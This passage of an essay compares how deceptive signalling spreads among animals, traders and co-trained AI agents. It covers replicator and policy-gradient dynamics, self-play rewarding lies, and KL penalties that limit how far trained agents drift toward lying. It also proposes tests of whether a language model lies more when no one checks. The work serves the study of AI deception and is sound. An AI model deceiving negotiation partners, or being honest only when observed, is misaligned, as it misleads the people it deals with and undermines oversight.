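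The law can penalize liars even when their victims can't deal with anyone else. But it acts on people and companies, so it affects a trained agent only indirectly. A company that pays a fine for its sales agent's false claims might retrain or withdraw the agent. If it does neither, the agent's policy stays the same, and any further training still rewards the claims unless someone includes the fine in the reward.

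### Which comparisons carry over

The table compares the three populations. The entries for animals and people are generalisations with many exceptions.

| | Signalling animals | People in markets | Co-trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is selected | Genes, through survival and reproduction | Habits, business methods and firms, largely through profit | Weights, instructions or whole agents, through reward |
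| What is inherited | Genes and some learned behaviour | Norms, laws and tactics, as well as genes | Weights and instructions, copied exactly or with changes |
| Speed of change | Usually many generations, though individuals can also learn | Minutes for one person's tactics, years for norms and laws | Potentially thousands of games in a day |
| Relatedness | From none to complete, and it affects shared interests | Usually negligible between traders | Copies may be identical, but rewards determine their shared interests |
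| Cost of signals | Often substantial, through production or punishment | Low for talk, higher for guarantees and deposits | Usually close to zero unless the developer adds a cost |
| Starting dispositions | Evolved signals and responses | Aversion to lying and concern for reputation | None with random weights, a mixture of human habits in language models |
| Outside enforcement | Usually none beyond other animals | Courts, regulators and trading platforms | Only what developers or operators provide |

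The differences in what changes and how fast are not always fundamental, because some learning rules behave exactly like a standard model of natural selection. In the replicator equation, which McNally and Jackson use, the share xᵢ of strategy i in a population changes at the rate

xᵢ(Wᵢ − W̄),

where Wᵢ is the average payoff of that strategy and W̄ is the average over the whole population. Now consider a single learner that chooses action i with probability xᵢ. After a reward R between 0 and 1, it moves the probability of its latest action a fraction αR of the way towards 1 and shrinks the others in proportion. Averaged over its choices, xᵢ changes by αxᵢ(Wᵢ − W̄). One learner trying different actions therefore changes on average as a whole population of animals would. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite several proofs that learning algorithms can produce these dynamics.

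The policy-gradient seller in the bargaining example learns in a way that is similar, but not identical, to the replicator equation. Let x be the probability of the inflated ask and Δ the extra profit it earns. The replicator equation changes x at the rate x(1 − x)Δ, and the policy gradient changes it at x²(1 − x)²Δ, apart from the step size. Both make the inflated ask more common if Δ is positive. But when x is 0.01, the policy gradient is about 100 times slower, so a rare lie can take much longer to spread. The two are even less alike in a large network, where reinforcing one statement changes the probability of many others.

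Biological results about which behaviour will spread can therefore be useful for trained agents, as long as reward has the same role as fitness. The comparison most often fails over relatedness. Suppose a lie increases the sender's reward by 1 and reduces the receiver's by 2, and both are copies of one network. Ordinary self-play reinforces the lie because it rewards each copy separately. If a developer instead made many networks, had each play against its own copies, and kept the networks with the highest total reward, the lie would lower a network's total by 1 and tend to disappear. Only the second procedure resembles selection on colonies of clones, although the copies are identical in both.

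Copying between agents can also create a shared interest. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes robots that learn from one another and may lower their own chances of survival to help the robots they share information with. The same could happen among language-model agents that copy one another's instructions, if an instruction to help other agents spreads mainly among the agents that benefit from it.

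The argument from costly signals applies poorly to text, because a false sentence takes no more effort to produce than a true one. A developer could charge agents for making claims, but the Sidney game shows that a flat charge works only if honest senders gain more from being believed than liars do. Both contractors bidding for the online shop want the same contract, so if each promise cost them $100, a contractor that could not finish in 14 days would have about as much reason to pay as one that could. A refundable deposit would work better, because only a contractor that missed the deadline would lose it.

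### Learners that begin with human language

The robots and Q-learners started without any habits, so their signals came entirely from selection or chance. Language models learn from human text, absorbing its arguments for honesty and examples of people keeping their word along with its manipulative tactics. A model can therefore refuse to lie before any game has rewarded honesty.

Early learning also differs when agents start with words that already have meanings. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, selfish agents had to give meaning to arbitrary symbols, and their messages ended up carrying almost no information. A language-model buyer already understands the sentence "I lose money on anything below 0.47" and may believe it. The untrained buyers and sellers in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery negotiations were mildly trusting, so a false claim had some chance of working in the first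 game. Theories in which communication must evolve before anyone can exploit it may therefore underestimate how soon language models can deceive.

Language models may also deceive differently from table-based learners. *Catch me if you can*, a study of how wild mice avoid capture, describes four levels of animal deception proposed by Robert Mitchell. At the third level, an animal learns a misleading behaviour because it brings rewards, without intending to deceive. At the fourth, it intends to deceive. A table-based learner fits the third level at most. A language model that privately works out what its partner believes, then chooses a message to change that belief, looks more like the fourth. Habit could still explain much of what the model says, and its written reasoning may not be the real cause of the message.

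Language models may not have inherited the human aversion to lying at anything like its measured strength. Their training text contains many statements about honesty, but predicting those statements is different from giving up money to be honest. A researcher could adapt the die-roll test by giving a model a random number, rewarding higher reports, and calculating how much of the possible gain it gives up. Repeating the test after training the model as a seller would show whether bargaining had weakened its honesty outside the market. The researcher could also tell the model in some trials that someone will check its report, and in others that no one will. If its honesty fell only when no one would check, that would suggest a concern with appearances or detection rather than a general reluctance to lie.

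A tendency towards honesty can slow the effect of competitive training even if it does not prevent it. In the bargaining example, the seller initially chose the inflated ask half the time and needed about 25 steps to reach 90%. With the same average updates, a seller that started at 1% would need about 200 steps just to reach 50%, and one that started at 0.1% would need about 1,900. The same calculation applies to a false claim that increases profit by the same amount. In practice the delay could be longer, because training cannot reinforce a claim until the model makes it.

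The delay can become lasting protection if training also penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour, as in the grocery experiment. A common form of this penalty is k times the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π₀ is the original policy and k sets the size of the penalty. If a lie earns Δ more than the truth, the best trade-off between reward and drift is

odds of lying after training = odds before training × e^(Δ/k).

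Suppose the model originally lies 1% of the time and a lie earns an extra 0.053. Training would raise the rate to only about 3% with a penalty weight of k = 0.05, but to about 67% with k = 0.01. A model that already lies half the time would reach about 74% even with the stronger penalty, because the penalty preserves the model's original habits, including dishonest ones.
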